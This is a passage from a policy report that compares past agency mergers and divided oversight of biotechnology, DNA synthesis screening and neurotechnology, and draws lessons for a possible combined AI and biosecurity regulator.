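Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, more than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic supplies for almost a week. The House committee concluded that FEMA's problems with staffing, training and organisation had made its poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster of that size.

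The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe, even before it joined DHS. The inspector general's ten-year review supports this. FEMA stopped holding large-scale exercises in 1998, its exercise budget fell by more than 90% over the decade, and it went through more than five reorganisations.

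Other explanations have little to do with organisation. One is the size of the storm. FEMA gave record amounts of help, and the House committee thought it might have coped with a smaller storm. The senators found that Brown lacked the leadership skills the job needed and had deliberately failed to communicate with Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor. They also blamed the state and the city of New Orleans, where the fire department owned no boats.

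The merger probably weakened FEMA, which was already weak. Most of the damage seems to have come from mission dilution, because FEMA's staff were asking for money to plan and train and would have used it. But some came from separating preparedness from response, so that the people who would respond to a flood no longer managed the grants that helped states prepare for one. FEMA's history is therefore a warning about both joining a department with one dominant mission and splitting closely connected work between offices.

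FEMA's decline was easy to miss, because the agency coped well with several hurricanes in the Southeast in 2004, after more than a year inside DHS. Dave Liebersbach, then president of an association of state emergency managers, told Congress in April 2005 that this success rested on programmes from before the merger. He feared that the government would fail a similar test in five years. Hurricane Katrina struck four months after his testimony. A combined AI regulator could likewise do well for a year or two on expertise and habits that it was no longer maintaining.

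After Hurricane Katrina, Congress considered replacing FEMA. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, argued in Brookings' *Abolish FEMA* that the agency was "beyond repair" and that a new authority should reunite preparedness with response. The committee wanted to keep the authority inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), because independence would cut it off from the department's resources. Congress would have to approve any large cuts to the authority's budget or staff, according to ISHN's *Abolish & rebuild FEMA, Senate panel suggests*. JURIST's *Senate inquiry recommends scrapping FEMA after Katrina disaster* (2006) reports that former FEMA director Michael Brown and some DHS staff dismissed the idea as bureaucratic reshuffling.

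Congress eventually kept FEMA's name but changed its terms through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned most preparedness work to FEMA, barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing its functions, and required its head to have emergency management experience. FEMA recovered slowly. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) found that its day-to-day operations still had to compete with other DHS priorities for money. Jadacki (2008), a deputy inspector general at DHS, testified that FEMA was better prepared for a catastrophe but still had much to do.

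Legal protection also depends on enforcement. In August 2025, more than 180 current and former FEMA employees wrote to Congress that the Trump administration was undoing the 2006 reforms. One of their objections was that FEMA's acting leader lacked the experience the law requires.

### The Coast Guard after the same merger

The Coast Guard joined DHS on the same day as FEMA, and the Senate committee singled out its rescues after Katrina as a success. The Coast Guard had trained for disasters, moved its crews and equipment out of the storm's path but kept them close, and let front-line commanders make decisions. Being part of DHS therefore can't by itself explain FEMA's failure.

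The Coast Guard and FEMA joined DHS on different terms. The law that created DHS required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact, but FEMA got much the same protection only after Katrina. The Coast Guard's budget also grew by 32% in real terms from 2001 to 2003.

After September 11, the Coast Guard shifted use of its boats, ships and aircraft away from its older missions, according to GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004), which compared hours of use before the attacks with those in fiscal 2003.

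| Mission | Change in hours of use | Result in 2001 | Result in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | up more than twelvefold | not assessed | not assessed |
| Search and rescue | −22% | 84.2% of people in distress saved | 87.7% |
| Domestic fisheries | −26% | 98.6% of fishermen obeying the rules | 97.1% |
| Drug interdiction | −44% | 11.7% of cocaine seized | not yet known |

The merger did not cause most of this. GAO's baseline is the period before September 11, and the Coast Guard was part of DHS for only the last seven months of fiscal 2003. It would surely have guarded more ports after the attacks whichever department it belonged to.

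The Coast Guard's results held up surprisingly well, and officials credited better technology and intelligence, as well as fewer distress calls. But some of the measures could hide neglect. The Coast Guard caught 153 foreign boats fishing illegally in American waters, down from 219. This counted as an improvement, but GAO noted that fewer patrols could also mean fewer sightings. Similarly, an AI regulator that tested fewer models might find fewer dangerous ones and report the drop as progress.

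### Ofcom and the convergence of communications

Britain's Office of Communications (Ofcom) opened on December 29, 2003, replacing five regulators that between them covered telephones, television, radio, broadcasting standards and the radio spectrum. The government argued mainly that the technologies were converging. People were starting to watch television on mobile phones, for example, and some companies had to deal with several regulators that did not always cooperate well.

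The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) put the cost of the merger at at least £80 million, mostly for computers, redundancies, professional fees and empty offices. Ministers had estimated £5 million for the early planning but had never estimated the total. They also paid consultants about £4.5 million for a detailed design of the new organisation, much of which Ofcom's chief executive revisited after taking the job.

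Ofcom cost £122 million to run in 2004–05, about 12% less than the £139 million that the auditors estimated the five old regulators would have cost. The £139 million includes £11 million for new legal duties and for a tax that three of the five had been able to reclaim. On the auditors' figures, which include a forecast for 2006–07, Ofcom would save about £46 million in its first three years. At that rate, it would recover the cost of the merger in a little over five years.

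A 12% saving lets an agency do about 14% more work for the same money. That is slightly more than the 11% that the merger in the earlier illustration needed to break even on total value, but far too little to restore its prevention staff. Ofcom's example suggests that savings of that size are possible, at least when five organisations with separate offices and computer systems merge.

The companies that the auditors interviewed were very positive about Ofcom's joined-up approach and its capability. Several said the old regulators could not have made one of Ofcom's main early decisions, which opened the lines between homes and local telephone exchanges to BT's competitors. But companies had mixed views on whether the merger had reduced duplication or the number of contacts they had to deal with. This weakens the argument that a combined AI regulator would give companies a single contact point,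 because Ofcom was designed to provide one.

It is still unclear whether Ofcom regulates better than its predecessors did. The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010) reports that auditors put Ofcom's spending 27% below that of the old regulators, but could not tell whether Ofcom was meeting its objectives because it did not publish how it measured success. A parliamentary committee then found it impossible to say whether Ofcom had recovered the cost of the merger, according to *Ofcom must do more to prove value for money, finds Commons report*. A merged agency could also have low running costs because it is neglecting something that nobody measures.

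Ofcom has since begun regulating postal services, the BBC and online safety. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it responsible for checking how social networks, search engines and other services deal with illegal content and protect children. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, far more than it had ever licensed in broadcasting.

Ofcom had five years to prepare for regulating online safety, from February 2020, when ministers named it as their preferred regulator, to March 2025, when the first duties became enforceable. In that time it gained experience by enforcing a smaller set of rules for video-sharing platforms, hired hundreds of people and set up a separate online safety group. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom charge fees to the larger online companies, so telephone companies and broadcasters don't have to pay for the new work. Child-safety campaigners have complained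 that Ofcom is too slow and cautious, though Parliament caused much of the delay by taking years to pass the law. It is too early to know whether online safety has drawn attention away from Ofcom's older duties.

### The FDA and products that belong to two centres

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates several technologies through separate centres for drugs, biological products such as vaccines, and medical devices, including brain implants. Each centre has its own reviewers and procedures. This resembles bundling in which each field has its own bureau, and it creates a problem whenever a company combines two kinds of product.

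One example is the drug-coated stent, a small metal tube that holds a narrowed artery open. The body often reacts to a stent by growing new tissue that narrows the artery again, so manufacturers coat the tube with a drug that slows the growth. The device centre can judge whether the metal will crack, and the drug centre can judge whether the dose is safe.

Congress requires the FDA to give one centre the lead on each combination product, according to the product's "primary mode of action". In 2002 it ordered the agency to set up an Office of Combination Products to make these assignments and keep the reviews on time. The FDA (2005) turned its criteria for assigning products into a formal rule, structured as a series of questions.

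1. What does each part do for the patient? The tube props the artery open, and the drug limits the regrowth of tissue.
2. Which of these actions is the most important to the treatment? If the answer is reasonably certain, the centre that regulates that part takes the lead.
3. If it isn't, does a centre already oversee combination products that raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness? That centre takes the lead.
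4. If no centre does, which has the most expertise in the new product's main safety and effectiveness questions?

The second question settles the stent's case. The FDA concluded in its *Jurisdictional update drug eluting cardiovascular stents* that the device's action was primary. Without the tube, the drug would have no open artery to protect. The device centre therefore led the reviews and consulted the drug centre. The Gray Sheet's *Combo product QSR* (2004) explains that the fourth question is for products with no precedent.

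A company that wants certainty can request a formal decision from the FDA and recommend a centre. If the FDA doesn't answer within 60 days, the company's recommendation stands. This deadline is clever because officials who can't agree lose the right to decide. A similar deadline would be riskier for frontier AI, since a company could get its preferred regulator just because two agencies were still arguing.

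The assignment matters to companies because getting a new drug approved usually takes more evidence, time and money than getting a device approved. Prevor, a French company, sued after the FDA assigned its skin wash for chemical splashes to the drug centre. Federal judges ruled against the agency in 2012 and 2014, finding that it had defined chemical action too broadly. In 2016, Congress specified that the FDA could not classify a combination product as a drug just because it has some chemical action. The Gray Sheet reports that the FDA later proposed to drop one of the two ways of appealing an assignment, while still letting companies appeal to more senior officials.

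The 2005 rule settles who leads a review but doesn't make the review easy. Boam, an FDA official quoted in Medical Device Daily, admitted that the agency was "still learning how to handle and communicate these issues" with drug-coated stents, and added that most companies were not used to combination products either. Manufacturers mostly welcomed the rule, according to MD+DI's *Combination Products* (2005), but they may have valued its predictability more than its effect on safety.

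The stents also show the limits of consultation. In 2006, after the FDA had approved the first models, studies linked them to a small increase in blood clots a year or more after treatment. The danger may have come from the combination of drug and device, with the drug and its coating slowing the healing of the artery. Any arrangement of offices might have missed this risk, because it became apparent only after several years and in large numbers of patients. The FDA's outside advisers concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risk in approved uses.

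### The embryo and tissue merger that Britain abandoned

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos. The Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which opened in 2005, regulates the storage and use of other human tissue. The Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) proposed replacing both with a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos (RATE). The two seemed a good fit because both license and inspect places that store human cells.

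A joint committee of both houses of Parliament rejected the plan in August 2007. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Reproducing regulation*, the committee thought that two separate bodies would each have enough members with the relevant expertise. These members sit on the authorities' boards, where they settle difficult cases and set policy. A merged authority could have employed every specialist from both bodies and still had too few board members who understood embryo research. The FSA had a similar problem, as its board spent little time on the soundness of banks.

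The committee also saw embryos and tissue as separate areas. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had warned in its submission, *Joint Committee on the draft Human Tissues and Embryos Bill*, that RATE's remit would be too large for it to work quickly and effectively. In the Science Media Centre's *response to scrutiny committee report*, the fertility specialist Peter Braude welcomed the rejection. He said the public already knew what the HFEA did, and he thought the two authorities could work together instead.

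The government dropped the merger that autumn. RATE was never created, so nobody can check whether the committee was right. Many witnesses worked in the fields it would have regulated, and may simply have preferred regulators they knew. But they were not asking for weaker oversight, and their objection was specific enough to test against other proposals.

In 2010 a new government tried again, planning to abolish both authorities and give most of their work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes across England. This was a worse fit than RATE, since embryo research would have been a tiny part of a very large inspectorate's work. Ministers gave up the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation objected. Justin McCracken, a former head of the Health Protection Agency, then reviewed the two authorities and recommended that they stay separate but share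 more support services. They later shared a finance director, which saved some money without requiring anyone to judge an unfamiliar science.

### Conditions that recur

Combining fields seems to work better when one decision draws on skills from both. Opening up telephone lines affected broadband, telephone calls and eventually television, so Ofcom could use its combined knowledge. Embryos and tissue are scientifically closer than telephones and television, but deciding whether to allow a new kind of embryo research has little to do with deciding how a hospital should store tissue samples. A government considering a merger of AI and biotechnology oversight should therefore look at the decisions officials would make each week. They would need both kinds of expertise to decide whether a model that helps with pathogens should be released, but not to decide whether to approve a gene-edited tomato.

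Protected budgets and functions also helped, although the evidence is mostly the contrast between the Coast Guard and FEMA, which differed in other ways too, such as size and military discipline. Protection didn't stop the Coast Guard from spending fewer hours on fisheries. A law that protects a budget should probably protect some activities too, for instance by requiring a minimum number of exercises or model tests each year.

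Products on the border between two fields need a rule that names a lead office before a dispute starts. The FDA's rule would not fit frontier AI well, because a stent has one purpose while a general-purpose model has thousands. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. If the higher rating decided the lead, a cyber office would take charge and only consult biosecurity officials, even though a pandemic could kill far more people than a network attack. It would be better to assign a lead for each danger and let either office delay the release. The FDA's later questions, about precedent and expertise, could then settle who leads on a danger that falls under both offices.

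The last condition is time. FEMA had been part of DHS for about two and a half years when Katrina struck, and the department had issued its new national response plan only eight months earlier. Staff were still learning the plan when they had to use it, and the inspector general found that this significantly slowed the initial response. Ofcom opened three years after it was announced, and it still kept 45 of the old regulators' 70 computer systems running to avoid interrupting their work. It also faced no emergency comparable to a hurricane in its first years.

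A merged AI regulator announced in early 2027 would open in 2030 if it took as long to set up as Ofcom did, and the companies it would regulate would release many new models in the meantime. Parliament made Ofcom's transition easier by passing a short law in 2002 that let the new agency hire leaders and plan before it had any regulatory powers, while the old regulators kept working. A government could do the same for AI and leave the existing testers where they are until the new agency can take over their work.

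## Histories of biotechnology and neurotechnology oversight without a single agency

The United States has never had a single regulator for biotechnology. In 1986 the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The reasoning was that an engineered tomato is still a tomato, so the agency that already regulated tomatoes could regulate it under existing law. The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but kept this approach. Neurotechnology has never had such a framework. Both fields are useful comparisons for the mergers described above because they show which problems appear when a government does not merge agencies.

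### One crop and three agencies

Under the framework, the FDA regulates food, animal feed, medicines and most engineered animals. The EPA regulates pesticides, including any that a plant produces, and new microbes for industrial use. The USDA regulates plants that might harm other plants, along with veterinary vaccines. Many products fall under only one agency, but insect-resistant corn falls under all three.

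StarLink was a corn of this kind, with a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. The USDA decided the plant posed no threat to other crops, so farmers could grow it freely. The EPA reviewed the protein as a pesticide and noticed that it broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do, so in 1998 it approved the corn for animal feed but not for people. The FDA's job was to keep unapproved substances out of food, but its safety consultations with crop developers were voluntary and still are.

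The approval relied on farmers and grain merchants to keep StarLink apart from other corn. They didn't, and none of the three agencies routinely checked. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory it hired had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and USDA bought back contaminated seed. Federal health investigators found no evidence that the protein had caused the allergic reactions people reported.

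The division between agencies was partly to blame. The EPA had set a condition that depended on how grain travels from farm to factory, which USDA understood much better. But a legal duty to consult USDA might have been enough to catch the mistake. The EPA later dealt with the problem alone, by refusing to approve any more crops for animal feed only.

Reviewers found other gaps. In 2008 Congress's auditors counted six known cases of unauthorised engineered crops entering the food or feed supply, or crops meant for it. The three agencies also had no joint programme for monitoring engineered crops after they reached the market, the auditors found. The National Academies warned in 2017 that new products could overwhelm the agencies' staff, and that some would not clearly fit any existing law.

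Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes whose female offspring die young, and it wanted to test them in Florida. The FDA spent years treating the insect as an animal drug and cleared a trial in 2016. In 2017 the government decided that a mosquito meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes counts as a pesticide, and Oxitec had to start again at the EPA. The first release took place in 2021. A single biotechnology agency would probably have saved much of that time, and so would an earlier decision about which agency was in charge.

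Gaps in oversight can also come from the wording of a law. USDA's power over engineered plants came from a law about plant pests, which usually applied because developers had used genetic material from a pest. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts presented a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass made without any such material, and USDA concluded that it had no authority to regulate the plant. No other agency was set to review it, and merging USDA with the EPA and the FDA would not have changed the law. USDA rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal court threw out the new version in December 2024.

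### DNA screening, a risk that no agency owned

Synthetic DNA fits the framework even less well, because a tube of it is usually not a food, a medicine, a pesticide or a plant. In 2002 scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended that suppliers face mandatory screening standards and that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them.

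The government took almost 18 years to adopt the second idea and still hasn't adopted the first. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that an interagency group chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because officials could update it quickly as the science changed. The health department published the guidance in 2010 and did not replace it until 2023. A review that began in 2018 lapsed before making progress, and officials had to restart it in 2020.

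DNA synthesis companies did much better than this record suggests. They had begun screening orders before the government issued voluntary guidance on how to do it, and a 2015 review found widespread compliance with that guidance. But as the price of DNA fell, careful companies were paying for expert staff, an expense their less careful competitors avoided.

The slow revision looks like mission dilution across several agencies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body created by Congress, found that responsibility for DNA screening lay with the health department, the FBI and the White House. According to NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, many agencies with biosecurity duties see them as peripheral and have little incentive to take them on.

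| Version | Who must comply | Shortest dangerous stretch to detect | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody | 200 letters | Nobody |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody | 50 letters | Nobody |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal research money | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| November 2026 policy | Buyers with federal life sciences money | 50 letters | NIST, which also tests the screening software |
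| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers selling in the United States | For the Commerce Department to decide | Auditors, with surprise tests |

The first binding rule on nucleic acid synthesis screening came out of AI policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released that April, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. Starting April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders.

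Attaching DNA screening to AI policy helped it advance but also exposed it to the politics of AI. President Trump rescinded the AI order in January 2025. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this put the screening framework's standing in doubt, although screening had support in both parties. A combined regulator for AI and biosecurity would run the same risk on a larger scale, since a president or Congress that turned against its AI work could unintentionally damage its biosecurity work.

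The AI order also assigned work to two agencies, but this was not enough to get the work done. NIST was supposed to write technical specifications for screening, and the Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop ways to stress-test the screening. Epstein and colleagues found that neither had done so by the time Trump rescinded the order, about 15 months after it was issued.

In May 2025, nine days after the framework's requirements were due to start, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a June letter that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. The White House issued one on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

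The new policy is much stronger than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must run every order of 50 letters or more through NIST-verified software, check who their customers are and report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

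The rules' main weakness is that they bind only people who take federal money, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Privately funded work makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

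*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several other problems that biologists have raised, drawing on an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to carry it out.

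Only Congress can do much about the private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill in the last row of the table, would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers in the United States. Its sponsors are Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The rules would also have to include a way to spot orders that a customer had split among several suppliers, which addresses Esvelt's worry.

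Support for a law of this kind is unusually broad. Several DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, back the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is welcome, though AI companies give up little by asking for rules that apply to others. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in 2027.

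### Proposals for one biosecurity agency

The same record has persuaded several groups that the United States needs a single biosecurity agency. Their proposals differ on which powers the agency would take over and on how to handle biological AI models, which developers train on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. These models can be small and specialised, and many come from university laboratories, so an agency responsible only for frontier AI might never see them.

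| Proposal | Powers that would move | Would it cover biological AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| NSCEB, 2025 | Control of dangerous pathogens and DNA screening at once; other biosafety rules over time | Only by helping other agencies adapt their policies |
| NTI, 2025 | Left open | No; it would coordinate with CAISI |
| National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, 2024 | Most federal biosafety and biosecurity rules, from five or more agencies | It would assess their risks and propose safeguards |
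| FAS, 2026 | Left open | Yes in principle, with no powers specified |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill, 2026 | None yet; OSTP would study what to consolidate | No |

NSCEB wants Congress to create the new body inside the Commerce Department. The new body would immediately take over the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the health and agriculture departments control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It would also enforce DNA screening, license the highest-security laboratories and fund research on safety tools. NSCEB objects to the present system partly because laboratories waste effort on several inspections that cover the same questions on different timetables. The new body would also help other agencies adapt their policies where biology overlaps with another technology, for example by working with the cybersecurity agency CISA on rules for biological data and algorithms.

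NTI agrees with NSCEB that the country needs such an agency but wants it to be independent. In September 2025, it recommended that the agency cover human, animal and plant health and coordinate with CAISI on problems involving AI. It also asked Congress to give CAISI at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology. NTI therefore supports consolidation within biology but would leave the work on AI models with CAISI.

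The broadest proposal is for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would take over the Select Agent Program, import permits for biological materials, rules for shipping infectious substances, and oversight of laboratory animal welfare and dual-use research (work that could help medicine or weapons). It would regulate private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. To avoid conflicts of interest, it would have no ties to any agency that funds biological research. It would also assess the risks of AI software for biological design and suggest safeguards, but the proposal gives it no power to stop a model's release.

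The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that each existing agency notices only the dangers its own tools can address. An agency with export controls, for example, looks for things it can stop at the border. FAS says any new institution would have to identify dangers first, then develop suitable tools and try them out before using them widely. The institution would also have to cover privately funded research, remote-controlled laboratories and AI-assisted design. FAS deliberately leaves open where the institution should be and which laws it should enforce.

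The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would give OSTP 90 days to list every federal biosecurity power, look for gaps and overlaps, and plan how to consolidate them. OSTP would then report to Congress on whether the plan requires a new agency. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, hope this will lead to a central hub for oversight, though they call the 90-day deadline ambitious. The only AI-like tools the bill mentions are models that NIST would build to predict what an unfamiliar DNA sequence does.

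None of these proposals would clearly let a biosecurity agency hold back a dangerous AI model, and none would give such an agency oversight of frontier AI. Biosecurity experts tend to want to merge oversight within biology and work with whoever oversees AI. This is some evidence against joining oversight of the two fields, although most of these groups were asked about biology, or chose to write about it, and may not have considered a wider merger.

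### The case against a biosecurity agency

FAS claims that a single agency would have introduced basic DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. A recent case gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025 OSTP received a clear order to replace an existing framework within 90 days, and it took exactly 18 months to publish the replacement. Suppliers and buyers then have almost another year to comply. FAS could fairly answer that it wants a dedicated agency because OSTP is a small policy office with many other jobs and no inspectors. But the delay shows that putting one body in charge doesn't guarantee speed if its political superiors have other priorities.

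NSCEB recommends placing the new body in the Commerce Department, partly for the department's "culture of promoting innovation and economic development." That culture might make the body more useful to companies, but the Atomic Energy Commission got into trouble for promoting an industry while policing it. An independent agency would avoid this conflict, though it would lack the department's political protection and easy access to NIST's laboratories.

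A broader agency, such as a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, might also focus on routine inspections and neglect rare disasters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this because outsiders can count import permits and laboratory inspections but not the engineered pandemics that officials prevented.

Money is another obstacle, because no existing agency does much of what the proposed ones would do, and Congress couldn't staff them just by transferring people. Regulatory capture is also possible. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large DNA suppliers can afford to comply with screening rules more easily than small ones, so regulation may protect the large suppliers from competition. They would counter this with public NIST standards and a market of independent screening companies that small suppliers could hire.

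Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has proposed a way to cover biological AI models without merging regulators. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, asks Congress to let CAISI define which abilities make such a model dangerous and to revise the list at least every six months. CAISI would also develop tests for these models, including tests before release. Researchers have already used biological AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Pannu reports that developers often release new models without basic safety assessments.

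These models also cause problems for laboratory rules. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets safety conditions for genetic experiments, it assumes that a scientist has chosen each genetic change and can explain it. When an AI model writes the sequence, nobody has chosen the changes in that sense, and Pannu wants the NIH to say when a human expert must review the design. Setting that rule requires people who know laboratories, while testing the model requires people who know AI and biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening.

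Existing agencies already do some of this oversight. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a July policy that requires researchers, institutions and funders to evaluate and report on risky research. If such duties work, they weaken the case for a new agency, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

### Who oversees brain implants, headsets and brain data

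Neurotechnology oversight has a shorter history and depends mainly on what a company says its product is for. The FDA regulates any device sold to diagnose or treat a disease, which gives a single agency strong powers over medical implants. Brain implants are among the riskiest devices, so a company needs the FDA's permission even to test one on people. Reuters reported that the FDA rejected Neuralink's first request in 2022 over concerns that included the implant's battery and the possibility that its tiny wires would move inside the brain. The FDA approved a trial in May 2023.

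The FDA's powers are weaker after a product has been sold. Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave more than 350 blind people limited vision. When the company ran short of money, it stopped supporting the implant, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that users were left with devices nobody could repair or upgrade. The FDA can require a company to report faults, but it can't make a failing company keep supplying parts.

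The FDA generally treats a headset sold to record brain activity and help people relax or concentrate as a low-risk "general wellness" product and doesn't review it. The same hardware would need review if the company said it treated depression. The European Union has dealt with part of this problem without creating a neurotechnology regulator. It extended its medical device law to equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, whether or not the purpose is medical, but that provision doesn't cover headsets that only record.

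Brain data falls under yet another set of laws. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects brain recordings held by a hospital but usually not those held by a headset company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal authority over those companies and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can pursue a company that breaks its own privacy promises, but a company that makes few promises is less exposed to such cases, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to their users' neural data with no meaningful limits.

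Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act in September 2025 in response to such concerns. The bill would give the FTC a year, and authorise $10 million, to study how companies use neural data, which existing laws apply and what those laws don't cover. The FTC would consult other agencies and outside experts. OSTP would then write guidance on how federal agencies buy and use neurotechnology. The bill would give the FTC no new power over companies, and would mainly help Congress work out which powers to create.

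Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws set different requirements for companies. California's covers signals from nerves anywhere in the body, so it can apply to a wristband that reads them, while Connecticut's covers only signals from the brain and spinal cord. Colorado's protects neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. A single federal agency could not remove these differences unless a federal law overrode the state laws.

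Chile, which had no neurotechnology agency, amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later its Supreme Court enforced that protection by ordering the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The court also told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the broadest international text on the subject. It calls for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology on children, and warns against employers using it to monitor workers' productivity. Governments are not legally required to follow the recommendation, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

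Almost nobody has proposed putting neurotechnology and frontier AI under one regulator. UNESCO addressed AI in a separate recommendation in 2021. The MIND Act would assign its study to a consumer protection agency. The EU's AI Act mentions brain interfaces as one means by which an AI system could manipulate people, but leaves the approval of implants to the medical device system. The lack of interest is understandable. AI software decodes the brain signals, but regulators have to decide whether an implant will injure a patient and who may sell the recordings, and testing frontier models for hacking ability gives no special insight into either question.

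### What a merger would leave unchanged

If Congress had merged all these American agencies without changing any laws, Oxitec would probably have spent less time being passed between regulators. The merged agency might have revised the 2010 DNA guidance before 2023, and laboratories would fill in fewer forms. Most of these benefits are reductions in delay and duplication.

A merger would leave the most serious gaps open. The merged agency could not make a DNA supplier screen orders from private customers, because no law requires it. It would have no authority over Scotts' bluegrass, and it couldn't stop a headset company from selling brain data that its customers had agreed to hand over. In his 2025 order, Trump recognised this problem for privately funded biology by telling officials to draft legislation for any authority they lacked. Mehta and Hopkins report that the EU's proposed Biotech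 Act, rather than merging regulators, would make screening mandatory across the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and leave enforcement to the member states.

Supporters of consolidation can reasonably reply that the powers may be missing because jurisdiction is divided. They argue that an agency whose main job was biosecurity would have asked Congress for a screening law years ago, while the health department and the FBI had other things to ask for. This may well be true, and it fits NSCEB's finding that agencies treat the work as peripheral. But the screening bill that finally won real support came from a temporary commission, two senators and the DNA companies themselves. The bill would create the new power within a year and leave the question of a merger for later, which seems the right order.

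If the United States built a joint regulator for frontier AI and biosecurity from existing federal powers, the agency would have one director but very little to enforce. It would take over model tests that are voluntary and a DNA rule that binds only people who receive federal funding.

AI and biotechnology oversight have already moved closer together at NIST, which houses CAISI and, under the November policy, will also verify DNA screening software and test whether it can be fooled. NTI wants that testing to include sequences designed by AI, which would require expertise in both fields. NIST could therefore become the shared laboratory that some people propose, without any change in who regulates AI companies. But the policy makes the new duties subject to available funding, so DNA screening may have to compete with NIST's other work for money before any supplier is verified.

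## Experiments on how AI overlaps with biology, cybersecurity and neurotechnology

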